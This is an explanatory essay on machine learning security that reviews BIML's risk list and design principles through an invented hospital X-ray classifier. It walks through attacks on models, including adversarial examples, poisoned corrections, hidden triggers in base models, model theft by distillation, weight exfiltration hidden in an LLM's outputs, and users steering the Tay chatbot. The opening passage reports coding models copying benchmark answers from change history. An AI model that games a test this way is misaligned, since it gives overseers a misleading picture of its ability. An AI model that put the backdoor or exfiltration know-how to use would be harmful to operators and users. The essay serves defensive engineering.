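OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its advice, after finding that some models copied answers from a project's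 change history.

Leaked answers and shallow tests can make a model appear better than it is, while overly strict tests can make it appear worse. Inflated scores matter more to a customer choosing a coding tool. But OpenAI also uses such results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and there underestimating a model's ability could be more dangerous. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposed publishing rankings only with an audit trail that includes checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. This would let outsiders check a public test without having to trust a company that competes on it.

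### Attacks on a running system

Adversarial examples work because many tiny changes can add up. Consider a simple image classifier that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a learned weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, in whichever direction hurts most, the score moves by

Δ = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a linear model has weights of about 0.01 and takes an image of 10,000 pixels, changing each pixel by 1% of the brightness range in the direction that raises its score moves the score by about 1. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore work well under ordinary noise and still fail against someone who knows its weights. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

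McGraw and colleagues ranked these attacks first but complained that they got too much attention. The two positions are compatible, since even the largest risk can get more attention than it warrants. McGraw kept these attacks first when he cut the list to five for Dark Reading.

One argument for paying less attention to adversarial examples is that attackers seldom need invisible changes. A vandal who wants cars to drive through a junction can remove the stop sign. Changes need to be subtle mainly when a person also sees the input, or when the attacker can alter only a little of it. Under [input:2:controlled input stream], McGraw and colleagues listed people with a reason to mislead a system that judges them, such as loan applicants and political dissidents. Such people can often choose fairly freely what they submit. As a control, the group proposed using several kinds of sensor, so that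 an attacker would have to fool all of them at once.

One input risk that needs no attacker is [input:5:pre-processing replication], in which a system prepares data differently in training and in use. A hospital might train a model on body temperatures rescaled as (T − 37) / 0.5, so that a patient at 39 °C gets a value of 4. After deployment, another engineer's code subtracts the average temperature of the patients on the ward instead. If that average is 39 °C, the same patient gets a value of 0, which in the training data meant 37 °C, a normal temperature. McGraw and colleagues wrote that replicating the preparation could be difficult "for a number of reasons" but did not list any. A team can avoid this mistake by using the same code and stored constants in both places.

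Attackers can slowly manipulate online systems. Suppose an intrusion detector flags any network request whose size is more than 10 kilobytes from a running average, which starts at 100 kilobytes. After each accepted request, the detector moves the average 1% of the way towards that request's size. An attacker who wants to send a 150-kilobyte request first sends harmless requests at the upper limit, each of which raises the average by 0.1 kilobytes. After 400 of them, the average is 140 kilobytes and the detector accepts the attack.

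Ordinary traffic makes this much harder. If a share p of the requests come from the attacker and the rest are all 100 kilobytes, the average stops rising when the two pulls balance, at

10 × p / (1 − p) kilobytes above 100

With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can raise the average by only about 1.1 kilobytes, however long he continues. If he has more than half, he can raise it until the detector starts to reject ordinary requests. Those requests then no longer pull the average back, so he can move it wherever he likes. McGraw and colleagues wrote that online manipulation can be "reasonably easy", but in this example the ease depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. Their control, resetting the system to a known state, would also work here. If the operator reset the average after every 300 requests, the attacker could never get it high enough, though the detector would also lose whatever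 it had learned from genuine changes in traffic.

An attacker may also change the model's answers on their way to the user, without touching the model [output:1:direct]. If a credit-scoring service returns 0.82 and the bank receives 0.28, the bank's staff may suspect nothing, because they don't know how the model reaches its scores. Using standard security practice, the service can add a cryptographic signature to each answer so that the bank can detect any change made on the way. The signature would not help if the attacker had taken over the service.

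### Reused and stolen models

Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained. The simplest risk is that the model does not suit its new purpose, which BIML lists as [model:1:improper re-use]. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adults may work poorly in a children's toy. McGraw and colleagues asked groups that publish models to describe exactly what the models do and how they control the risks on BIML's list. These descriptions depend on the publisher's knowledge and honesty, so the toy's maker would still need to test the recogniser on children.

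A public base model can also help an attacker who cannot see inside the product built on it. Fine-tuning often leaves much of the base model nearly unchanged. The attacker downloads the base model, finds two inputs that it represents almost identically, and tries one of them on the product. If the product depends on the same representation, it will probably confuse the two inputs as well.

[model:2:Trojan] is the risk that a base model contains hidden behaviour. In 2020 the main question was whether anyone would bother to plant such behaviour, and McGraw and colleagues criticised practitioners who assumed that nobody would. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described in the previous section gave mixed results on whether hidden behaviour survives later clean training, so a customer can't safely assume that fine-tuning will remove it.

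Testing a model is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger can be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. A signed file proves that the model came from its publisher and has not been altered since, but the publisher may have planted the trigger or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Repeating the training run exactly would reveal a change made after training, but it would also reproduce any trigger that came from the data.

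In theft by querying, or [model:5:steal the box], an attacker copies a model using its answers. For example, a spam filter might add up a score for each word and report the total. An attacker can send an empty message to find the starting score and then one message for each word, so copying a filter that knows 10,000 words takes 10,001 queries. If the filter reports only "junk" or "not junk", he can still narrow down each score by trying different combinations of words, but he needs many more queries. Neural networks are too complicated to copy this way, so the attacker instead collects many answers and trains his own model to imitate them, which researchers call distillation.

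McGraw and colleagues advised developers to watch the output they provide. They noted elsewhere that keeping a system's design secret does not prevent others from copying it by distillation, which requires only the ability to query it. Limiting the number of queries or the detail in each answer makes copying harder, but also makes the service less useful to honest customers.

Someone who has broken into the operator's servers might steal the model's parameters and smuggle them out inside its ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes catching this by checking the answers against what the model should have produced. This is again difficult because a model can give different answers to the same request, even with a fixed seed, depending partly on how many other requests the server is handling. In a test of thousands of answers from OpenAI's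 service, such differences were rare and limited to a few positions in the text, so a thief would have little natural variation in which to hide the stolen data.

### Risks that arise when parts are combined

BIML's last ten entries concern the whole system or several components together.

| Entry | What goes wrong | What has to come together |
|---|---|---|
| system:1:black box discrimination | Biased answers lead to unfair treatment of a protected group | A biased model and decisions about people |
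| system:2:overconfidence | Users stop checking the answers | An imperfect model and users who trust it too much |
| system:3:loss of confidence | Users abandon a useful system after some mistakes | An imperfect model and users who expected perfection |
| system:4:public perception | A failure harms a company's reputation or influences policy | A visible mistake and an audience |
| system:5:error propagation | Later steps build on an earlier mistake | A model and a larger decision process |
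| system:6:cry wolf | Staff ignore a detector that raises too many alarms | A detector and the people who respond to it |
| system:7:data integrity | An attacker alters data on the way between components | Distant components and a network |
| system:8:insider | An employee abuses access | A person and the components within reach |
| system:9:API encoding | The system confuses data with commands | Outside input and a programming interface |
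| system:10:denial of service | An outage stops decisions, perhaps permanently | A system and an organisation that relies on it |

Testing the model alone would miss most of these problems because the harm depends on what happens to its output. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time may be fine for recommending films but unacceptable for granting parole. Insider risk is an exception, since one employee can poison a dataset without any interaction between components. It is system-wide only in the sense that it could affect any component.

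Errors can also accumulate. If a decision passes through three steps, each correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are correct in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. A later step may also receive an earlier step's result without any measure of its uncertainty. For example, a program might label a message as Spanish with 55% confidence but store only the word "Spanish". A junk mail filter would then apply its Spanish rules as if the language were certain.

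Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each mistake. If two fraud detectors each miss 20 fraudulent payments out of 1,000, they are equally accurate on that test. But if one misses $10 payments and the other misses $1,000 payments, the losses are $200 and $20,000. McGraw and colleagues described this as the difference between accuracy and utility.

People can put too much confidence in an imperfect system, or they can lose confidence in it. The group's example of lost confidence is what happens when self-driving cars kill pedestrians, and they warned against "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". Whether the public would be wrong to reject such cars depends on how often human drivers kill pedestrians in the same conditions, and without that comparison, distrust may be reasonable.

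A denial-of-service attack usually ends when the attacker stops, but McGraw and colleagues warned that it may be impossible to recover after a machine learning system fails, even if all the data survive. They did not explain why. One possible reason is the reproducibility problem described earlier, since retraining on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently. Another is that the staff who made the decisions before the system took over may have left.

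The group listed no controls for these ten risks, but the second half of their report, on general design principles, addresses some of them. For example, it recommends that a system trained offline lose access to its training data once training ends, which would limit what an insider could take. It has much less advice on overconfidence or discrimination. An engineer could address errors that spread by testing the whole decision process instead of the model alone, and prepare for outages by keeping a simpler system or some trained staff in reserve.

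### Tay

McGraw and colleagues used Tay as their example of public perception. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 messages. According to Ingram (2016), writing in Fortune, Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known woman in the games industry. Microsoft first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". It apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people.

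The group said Tay became racist, xenophobic and sexist because it had learned to converse from raw Twitter content. This is probably only part of the explanation. Users dictated many of the offensive posts by telling Tay to "repeat after me". Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in this feature or Tay had learned it. If it was built in, those posts had little to do with learning and would fit [system:9:API encoding] better, since anyone could put a command into what was supposed to be conversation. Other offensive posts were not repetitions, so a filter on that feature alone would not have solved the whole problem.

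Public perception was the consequence of these failures, so an engineer who looked up Tay under that entry would learn that it gave machine learning "a black eye", but not which part of the design to change. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Without being attacked, it got stuck telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest, and these messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

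### How much of this is security?

McGraw and colleagues justified their wide scope by arguing that security is an emergent property of a whole system, and that "no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure". An obvious objection is that this makes almost any defect a security risk. Their list even includes lost public trust in the entire field [output:6:eroding trust], for which their example is a program that generates unpleasant images or sounds.

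The argument also proves less than the group needed, because reliability can be necessary for security without every lapse in reliability being a security problem. A bank vault needs a working lock, and one that jams open is a security problem, but one that jams shut is only an inconvenience.

There are good reasons to look for risks from both accidents and attacks in one review. Engineers often can't tell in advance which mistakes an attacker could use. For example, a model's reliance on irrelevant features is a quality problem, but it becomes a security problem if someone learns to fake those features. McGraw wrote in his 2022 slides that insecure systems invite attacks, and a team that waits for evidence of an attacker may fix the design too late. The same review can cover accidents and attacks because both require someone to trace where the data go and what depends on them.

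Accidents and attacks often need different controls. A range check on temperatures will catch a hospital that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but an attacker who knows the permitted range will stay inside it. A team that labels both problems "security" may install a check that works against accidents and believe it has dealt with attackers too.

Discrimination fits the label least well. Suppose a lender's model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group because it relies on their postcodes. The system is working as built, and nobody has attacked it. Security reviews usually protect a system's owner and users from someone else, but here the applicants, who are outsiders, need protection from the owner. McGraw and colleagues were right that using such a system is irresponsible and sometimes illegal. But a security team may lack both the legal knowledge to judge the model and the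 authority to stop the lender from using it, so adding discrimination to that team's list could leave the problem with people who can't fix it.

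## One medical image classifier analysed by attacks, by risks and by design principles

BIML's report gives engineers three ways to examine a system: six categories of attack, a list of risks, and ten design principles. Applying all three to one system makes their results easier to compare. The report does not do this, so the example here uses an invented hospital and invented figures.

The hospital wants software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its engineers download a public base model trained on everyday photographs and fine-tune it on 50,000 of the hospital's past X-rays, labelled by radiologists. Staff at the hospital and at 20 partner clinics upload about 10,000 X-rays a month through a web page. For each one they get a label, "suspicious" or "clear", and the classifier's confidence in that label, from 0 to 1. A clinician who disagrees with a label can enter a correction,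 and the engineers retrain the classifier with the corrections every month.

The classifier falls between offline and online learning. It stays frozen for a month at a time, so tampering with the corrections has no effect on it until the next retraining.

### The six attack categories

With BIML's grid, an engineer asks how someone could manipulate the data, the input or the model, or extract information about them.

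Data manipulation is easiest through the correction form, where anyone with a clinician's password can enter false corrections. If 25 of a month's 500 corrections are false, they make up 5% of the new examples. If the engineers also retrain on the 50,000 old X-rays, the false corrections make up only about 0.05% of the training data. The experiments on language models described earlier suggest that this lower share may be little protection against a hidden trigger.

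To analyse input manipulation, the engineer has to identify someone with a motive. A partner clinic that earns money from each treatment could alter X-rays of healthy lungs until the classifier marks them as suspicious, then bill an insurer. The alterations would have to be subtle, because the insurer might ask to see the X-ray. The engineer looks for model manipulation in the base model, whose publisher could have trained it to misread any image with a small white square in one corner.

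An insurer with a copy of a customer's X-ray might use data extraction to test whether the X-ray was in the training data. If it was, the insurer could learn that the customer had been a patient at this hospital.

Model extraction means uploading many X-rays, recording the answers and training a copy on them. Besides saving money, the copy helps with forgery. Papernot explained that different models often make the same errors, so an altered image that fools the copy will probably fool the original too. The dishonest clinic could therefore test altered images on its own computer and upload only those that fool the copy. He also thought it unclear how a defender could tell queries used to train such a copy from ordinary ones.

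The classifier has little exposure to the last category, input extraction. McGraw and colleagues gave the example of reconstructing a recognisable face from a person's identity and the confidence score of a face-recognition system. One label and one number can't determine an X-ray with a million pixels. But an eavesdropper who intercepts "suspicious, 0.93" next to a patient's name learns her probable diagnosis, so the hospital should encrypt the classifier's outputs.

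An engineer could do all this analysis in an afternoon. It identifies the correction form, the upload page, the base model and the returned scores as places to defend, and it suggests who might attack them.

### Components and system-wide risks

Going through BIML's nine components takes longer and turns up problems that involve no attacker.

Many patients in the past X-rays were already being treated, so the images of collapsed lungs often include a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A model can score well by detecting the tube, but the hospital wants the classifier for patients who have not been treated yet and have no tube. The tube is a false feature, like the snow behind the wolves, and falls under [raw:9:data entanglement].

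Partner clinics may export their X-rays at a different brightness from the hospital's [input:5:pre-processing replication]. A base model trained on holiday pictures may be a poor starting point for X-rays [model:1:improper re-use]. A patient may ask the hospital to delete her data after the classifier has trained on them [raw:4:legal].

Monthly retraining risks [eval:5:catastrophic forgetting], in which new training overwrites something a model had learned. If the engineers retrain only on the latest corrections, and few of those show a collapsed lung in a child, the classifier may get worse at children's X-rays. McGraw and colleagues thought this risk was more apparent in the small networks of the early 1990s, but warned that large networks can also forget and that online systems are more susceptible. Mixing old X-rays into each retraining would help.

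### Why most of the alarms are false

BIML's entry on ignored alarms, [system:6:cry wolf], contains no figures. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it marks 95% of collapsed lungs as suspicious, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it marks 95% of the other X-rays as clear. One patient in 100 has a collapsed lung. For a month's 10,000 X-rays, the results are:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
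|---|---|---|---|
| Marked suspicious | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Marked clear | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%. In general, with a prevalence of p,

share of true alarms = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The healthy patients outnumber the sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the alarms to be true. Without that improvement, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be true at a clinic where one patient in 500 has a collapsed lung.

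The engineers could easily miss this in testing. If they test the classifier on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, it raises 950 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are true. The measured sensitivity and specificity are correct, but the test set has a very different mix of patients from the hospital. BIML lists this as [eval:2:bad eval data].

A classifier may still be useful even if only 16% of its alarms are true. If radiologists use it to decide which X-rays to read first, about one in six at the front of the queue shows a collapsed lung, compared with one in 100 without it. If each alarm pages the staff instead, they will probably start ignoring the pages within weeks. The severity of the risk depends on how the hospital uses the classifier's output, so nobody could assess it from the classifier alone.

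The false alarms also distort the corrections. Clinicians look closely at the 590 suspicious X-rays and correct 495 of them to "clear". Few people recheck the 9,410 clear ones, so the five missed patients may never produce a correction. In that case every correction pushes the classifier towards raising fewer alarms. The staff would welcome the drop in false alarms, while the number of missed patients could grow without anyone knowing. The same kind of feedback loop occurred in the junk mail filter whose users rarely corrected its mistakes.

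Reading a random sample of the clear X-rays is a poor way to find such rare errors, because a sample of 1,000 would contain a missed patient only about half the time. The hospital would learn more by following up patients who come back with a collapsed lung, and by testing each new version of the classifier on a fixed set of X-rays that includes enough known cases.

The next table lists what each analysis found.

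| Part of the system | Attack categories | Component and system-wide risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Hidden trigger | Hidden trigger; model unsuited to X-rays |
| Past X-rays | Insurer tests for a patient's X-ray | The same; chest drains as a false feature; requests for deletion |
| Monthly corrections | False corrections | False corrections; one-sided corrections; forgetting |
| Upload page | Altered X-rays | Altered X-rays; images prepared differently at partner clinics |
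| Label and score | Copying the classifier; intercepted diagnoses | Copying the classifier; scores that help attackers; altered answers |
| Testing | Nothing | Test set with the wrong mix of patients |
| Clinicians' response | Nothing | Ignored alarms; too much trust in "clear" |
| Whole service | Nothing | Insiders; outages; worse results for some groups of patients |

BIML's list of risks covers nearly everything that the attack categories cover, and a good deal more. The exception is the intercepted diagnosis, because the list includes people who alter answers on their way to the user but has no specific entry for people who only read them.

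### Ten principles and their origin

Neither analysis covers how to design the service better, but McGraw and colleagues offered ten principles for this, adapted to machine learning from *Building Secure Software*. They traced the principles to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1972, though the correct year is 1975, the year in their own reference list.

In their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explained how to protect stored information from unauthorised use or change. They listed eight design principles, plus two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. According to Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had drawn in 1974 from Multics, an early system that many people could use at once. Saltzer and Schroeder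 offered principles because, as they wrote on a page reproduced in Levchenko's (2017) lecture slides, *Principles*, nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws.

McGraw and Viega's ten principles are a different list. An early version appears in their series of articles for programmers, *Software security principles* (2000). They hoped that ten simple rules would prevent 90% of potential problems, a figure they offered as a rule of thumb. The matches in the middle column below are approximate.

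| Principle | Nearest principle of 1975 | A decision it affects at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weakest link | Work factor, loosely | Protect the correction form first |
| Practise defence in depth | None | Check corrections in several ways |
| Fail securely | Fail-safe defaults | Send unreadable X-rays to a radiologist |
| Follow the principle of least privilege | Least privilege | Keep training data off the web server |
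| Compartmentalise | Least privilege, in part | Separate the steps of retraining |
| Keep it simple | Economy of mechanism | Prefer one well-understood model to several |
| Promote privacy | None | Remove names and dates before training |
| Remember that hiding secrets is hard | Open design | Assume that attackers know the base model |
| Be reluctant to trust | None | Check what partner clinics send |
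| Use your community resources | Open design, in part | Choose a widely examined base model, then test it |

Securing the weakest link means spending money on defence where an attack is easiest. McGraw and colleagues suggested thinking of data as money and asking where it enters the system and whether anyone could introduce counterfeits. At the hospital, they could do so through the correction form. The weakest link may also be outside the software. McGraw and Viega described attackers who telephone a help desk, sound upset and persuade the staff to give them a password. An attacker who did this at the hospital could enter corrections as a clinician without knowing anything about machine learning.

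Defence in depth adds further checks in case one fails. The hospital could require a login, ask a second clinician to confirm each correction, and screen for accounts that suddenly enter far more corrections than usual. If each check independently stopped half of the false corrections, one in eight would get through. But the checks are independent only if they don't share a weakness. An attacker who gets one clinician's password from the help desk may also get a second clinician's, and could then confirm their own false corrections.

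McGraw and colleagues concluded that engineers could use community resources "hesitantly". They acknowledged that public scrutiny can improve a system, but mostly gave reasons for caution, such as base models published to attack the people who use them. The hospital cannot afford to train a base model itself, so for it the advice amounts to testing the one it downloads.

### Separating training from operation

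Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access it needs, for as short a time as possible. The web server needs the classifier and the X-ray just uploaded. It doesn't need the 50,000 old X-rays, so the engineers should keep them on another machine. An intruder who broke into the web server could then steal the classifier, along with any traces of patient data in its parameters, but not the old X-rays.

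McGraw and colleagues assumed an offline system when they recommended cutting off access to the data after training. The hospital retrains every month, so it can't cut off access permanently, but it could give the retraining program access to the training data on only one day a month, or 12 days a year instead of 365. The web server would be allowed to add corrections to a queue but not to read the training data or replace the classifier. Clinicians also need different rights for different tasks, since a doctor who may view a patient's X-ray doesn't necessarily need to change what the classifier learns from it.

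Compartmentalising is supposed to stop a break-in at one point from spreading. The engineers' diagram divides retraining into five steps: collect the corrections, prepare the images, train, test, and install the new version. But the engineers may have written all five as one scheduled program, running under one account in one software container. If the library that opens image files has a buffer overflow, an attacker could upload a file that exploits it and take control of the preparation step. Because nothing separates that step from the others, the attacker could also read the training data, change the test results and install their own classifier.

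This is why McGraw and colleagues warned against treating pipeline steps as trust boundaries. To build real boundaries, the hospital could run the preparation step under an account that can only write finished images to one folder. The training step, under a second account, would check the size and format of each image in that folder before using it. A third account, which neither step can access, would hold the test X-rays and control whether the new version is installed.

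Even good compartments can fail. McGraw and colleagues compared them to a submarine's sealed chambers, and added that these did not save the Kursk, a Russian submarine that sank in 2000.

### Confidence scores and failing securely

In 2000, failing securely was about what happens when a system breaks. McGraw and Viega used credit cards as their example. A shop's card reader contacted the card company, which checked for theft and unusual purchases. If the magnetic stripe did not work, the shop took a paper imprint of the card and skipped the checks. A thief could avoid the checks by running a stolen card over a magnet.

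The hospital could make the same mistake. If the program that sorts the radiologists' queue treats an X-ray with no result as "clear", a damaged file sends a patient to the back of the queue. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would prevent this. The page in Levchenko's slides shows their advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Their reason was that a mistake in a permission-based system usually refuses access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion-based system allows access and may go unnoticed. An X-ray should therefore lose its priority only if the classifier has explicitly marked it clear.

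In the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues instead applied the principle to how much a classifier should reveal when it is unsure. They also listed this as a risk, [inference:3:confidence scores]. A clinician who sees "clear, 0.55" knows to look again and might not if the result were only "clear", but the score also helps an attacker.

The clinic that wants a healthy X-ray marked as suspicious uploads the image and gets "clear, 0.93". It darkens a small patch, uploads the image again and gets "clear, 0.91". Because the score fell, the clinic keeps the change and tries another. Without scores, both uploads would return "clear" and the clinic could not tell that the change had helped.

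Withholding the scores slows this attack but does not stop it. The clinic could blend the healthy X-ray with a genuinely suspicious one and search for the mixture at which the label changes. Each upload halves the range of possible mixtures, so ten uploads narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Starting from that mixture, the clinic can look for small changes that make the picture more like the healthy one while the label stays "suspicious". This takes many more uploads than following the scores, and a limit on uploads would make it harder still.

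McGraw and colleagues recommended giving results only when the system is confident, and not sending low-confidence results to untrusted users. They admitted that this "seriously constrains the usual engineering approach". In a hospital, the uncertain cases are also those where a doctor most needs to know that the classifier is unsure. An attacker can also learn from a withheld result. If the page returns nothing whenever the score is below 0.8, he can tell from a blank result that he has pushed the score below that threshold.

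Papernot had made a similar suggestion in 2018 and expected attackers to adapt to whatever threshold the defender chose. His more serious objection was that attackers can manipulate confidence itself. A typical classifier computes an internal value for each label, here a for "suspicious" and b for "clear", and converts the two into a score:

confidence in "suspicious" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a is 1 and b is 0, the confidence is about 0.73. If an attacker alters the image so that a becomes 5, the confidence rises to over 0.99. A rule that withholds uncertain answers would not catch this attack, because the classifier is wrong with high confidence.

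The formula also makes the confidences in the two labels add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "neither". If a clinic uploads a knee X-ray by mistake, the classifier will still label it suspicious or clear, possibly with a high score. Papernot's own example was an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The model would have to put a nearsighted patient into one of these three groups.

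He suggested checking how well the training data support an answer. One method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, finds the training examples that the model represents most like the new image. The answer is well supported if nearly all of these examples have the same label, but the classifier should not be trusted on this image if their labels are mixed. The method would suit clinicians, since a radiologist could look at the similar X-rays and judge for herself.

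However, it conflicts with the rest of the design. The running service needs information about the training examples to find similar X-rays, and it needs the X-rays themselves to show them to radiologists. BIML's entry [alg:6:confidentiality] warns against using nearest-neighbour methods with sensitive medical records because the examples would be stored on production servers. The hospital would gain a better warning of uncertain answers but lose much of the protection of keeping the training data elsewhere.

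A workable compromise, which McGraw and colleagues also suggested, is to treat users differently. The hospital's radiologists would get the exact score. Partner clinics would get the label and be told whether a radiologist will review the X-ray, which the hospital would arrange for every uncertain case. A clinic could still tell roughly when the score is low, but could no longer see whether each small change helped. Somebody who steals a radiologist's password would still get the exact scores.

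### Papernot's use of the same tradition

Papernot went through Saltzer and Schroeder's original list, including the two principles they thought applied imperfectly. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) had already used the list to judge two techniques for protecting training data, and Papernot credited that paper as his inspiration.

His list contains several principles that BIML's ten leave out, including some that matter at the hospital. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open a lock, which is the reason to have a second clinician confirm each correction. Complete mediation means checking every request for authority, including a correction from a clinician who has lost her job since logging in. Compromise recording means keeping reliable evidence of a break-in. Smith judged that separation of privilege was still in wide use in 2012, but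 that distributed networks had made complete mediation obsolete because no single device has enough information to check everything.

Papernot proposed checking each update to a system that keeps learning. Engineers would train a candidate version, compare it with the current one on examples held back from training, and discard both the candidate and its new data if performance changed too much. He noted that this forces an attacker to make changes gradually.

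Comparing each candidate only with the current version doesn't stop a patient attacker. Suppose the hospital rejects any candidate whose sensitivity is more than two percentage points below the current version's. If false corrections lowered sensitivity by one point a month, each candidate would pass, and after a year sensitivity would have fallen from 95% to 83%. The engineers should therefore also compare each candidate with the first version. They need enough X-rays for the comparison, because with only 100 collapsed lungs in the test set, the measured sensitivity has a standard deviation of about two points from chance alone.

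The two lists differ on simplicity. McGraw and colleagues advised engineers to weigh a single simple algorithm against a combination of several, and to consider how well they understand each. Papernot pointed out that combining different systems usually harms ordinary computer security by adding complexity, but can improve the security of machine learning. His example, PATE, protects privacy by training separate models on parts of the data and having them vote, the same arrangement described earlier for deletion. If the hospital did this, it could also confine false corrections to one part of the data, but it would have many models to retrain and test every month.

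McGraw and colleagues called Papernot's perspective "operational", meaning concerned with protecting an existing system, and their own closer to engineering. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes him instead as using the principles to highlight how machine learning violates them, which is more accurate. Dividing the data among several models is a design decision that engineers have to make before training, and so is his suggestion that a system lose access to its training data afterwards, which McGraw and colleagues repeated. They also recommended logging users' queries, which is an operational measure. The clearer difference is in the intended reader. Papernot wanted to identify research that might one day lead to formal guarantees like those in cryptography, while McGraw and colleagues wanted to advise engineers who were already building systems.

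### What the analyses missed

The attack categories do not cover the false alarms, the chest drains or the one-sided corrections, because no attacker causes them. BIML's list includes all three but gives no way to compare them, so the engineer has to work out their severity herself. If tired clinicians begin to skip half of the alarms, they will overlook about 47 of the 95 patients whom the classifier correctly identified. An attacker whose false corrections lower the sensitivity by one percentage point causes one more missed patient a month. With these figures, ignored alarms are a far greater danger than the poisoning, although data poisoning is second in BIML's top ten and [system:6:cry wolf] is not in it. A hidden trigger that made the classifier miss one chosen patient would need a different calculation, since the harm would depend on who the patient was.

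The list also leaves the engineer to specify the attacker, and the risk in the entry on confidence scores depends heavily on who that is. Returning exact scores is probably safe if only the hospital's 30 radiologists can upload X-rays. It is less safe if 20 outside clinics can upload them, since some of those clinics profit from treatment, and it would be reckless on a public web page. The attack categories prompted more thought about motives, but they don't require it either.

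The ten principles improved the design most, but they depend on the other analyses to identify what needs protecting, and they often conflict. McGraw and colleagues conceded this and said that applying the principles takes a mature approach to managing risk. The hospital could not decide from the principles alone whether to show radiologists similar X-rays or keep those X-rays off the server.

All three analyses barely cover the ordinary software around the classifier, most of which McGraw and colleagues had deliberately set aside. In their entry on hosting, they advise engineers to protect servers against machine learning attacks and "the usual pile of computer security stuff". For a hospital, that includes ransomware, an unpatched web server and the help desk that resets passwords. Papernot wrote that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it.

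STRIDE, an older checklist, would help with some of this. Its repudiation category would lead an engineer reviewing the correction form to ask what happens if a clinician denies having entered a correction. No entry on BIML's list covers that question, though its advice to keep change logs for datasets would help answer it. But if all the doctors on a ward share one login, the log will show only that someone on the ward entered the correction.

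## Other analyses of whole machine learning systems

An attacker could break into the hospital's retraining program through the image library, which belongs to a layer that BIML mostly set aside. Other groups started their analyses from that layer, or from failures, assets or attackers, and where they started largely determined which problems they found.

### Bugs beneath the model

Most developers use a deep learning framework such as TensorFlow for tasks like opening image files and multiplying matrices, and the framework relies on many smaller packages by other people. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three frameworks together with these packages. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and depended on 97 other modules. Caffe had only about 127,000 lines but depended on 137 libraries.

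The researchers found dozens of bugs, and 15 of them received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. All 15 were in third-party packages, including 11 in OpenCV, a library for processing images. One was a textbook buffer overflow. OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for an image's colour table, but it took the number of colours from the image file without checking it. Xiao and colleagues used an image file with too high a colour count to gain control of a computer running a sample Caffe classifier. Another bug, in the mathematical package NumPy, could cause an endless loop, so a specially made sound file could hang a program that classifies city noises.

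Some bugs let an attacker write to memory, and could let them replace the classifier's answer directly. The result would look like a successful adversarial example, but the more robust representation BIML recommended would not prevent it, because the attack bypasses the model.

Xiao and colleagues also noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently. A person checking training images by eye could therefore approve a picture that the model receives in a different form.

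They found the bugs mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs. Many fuzzing tools look for inputs that make the program take a new path through its code. This approach works poorly inside a neural network because nearly every image goes through the same layers of calculation.

The three attack surfaces in this work (malformed inputs, training data and models) closely match parts of BIML's diagram. But Xiao and colleagues looked for bugs, whereas BIML looked for flaws, so a team using only one analysis would miss most of what the other covers. Framework bugs have remained a large problem. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 3,049 vulnerabilities from public records and open-source tools and concluded that they were harder to detect and fix than those in traditional software.

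### Microsoft's list of failures

Two months before BIML's report, researchers at Microsoft and Harvard published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list of machine learning failures caused by attacks or accidents. They drew on a field that had produced more than 200 papers on attacks in two years, and revised their first version after trying it with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners. Programmers and lawyers in these trials often equated machine learning failures with familiar attacks such as data theft, so the researchers tried to explain the differences.

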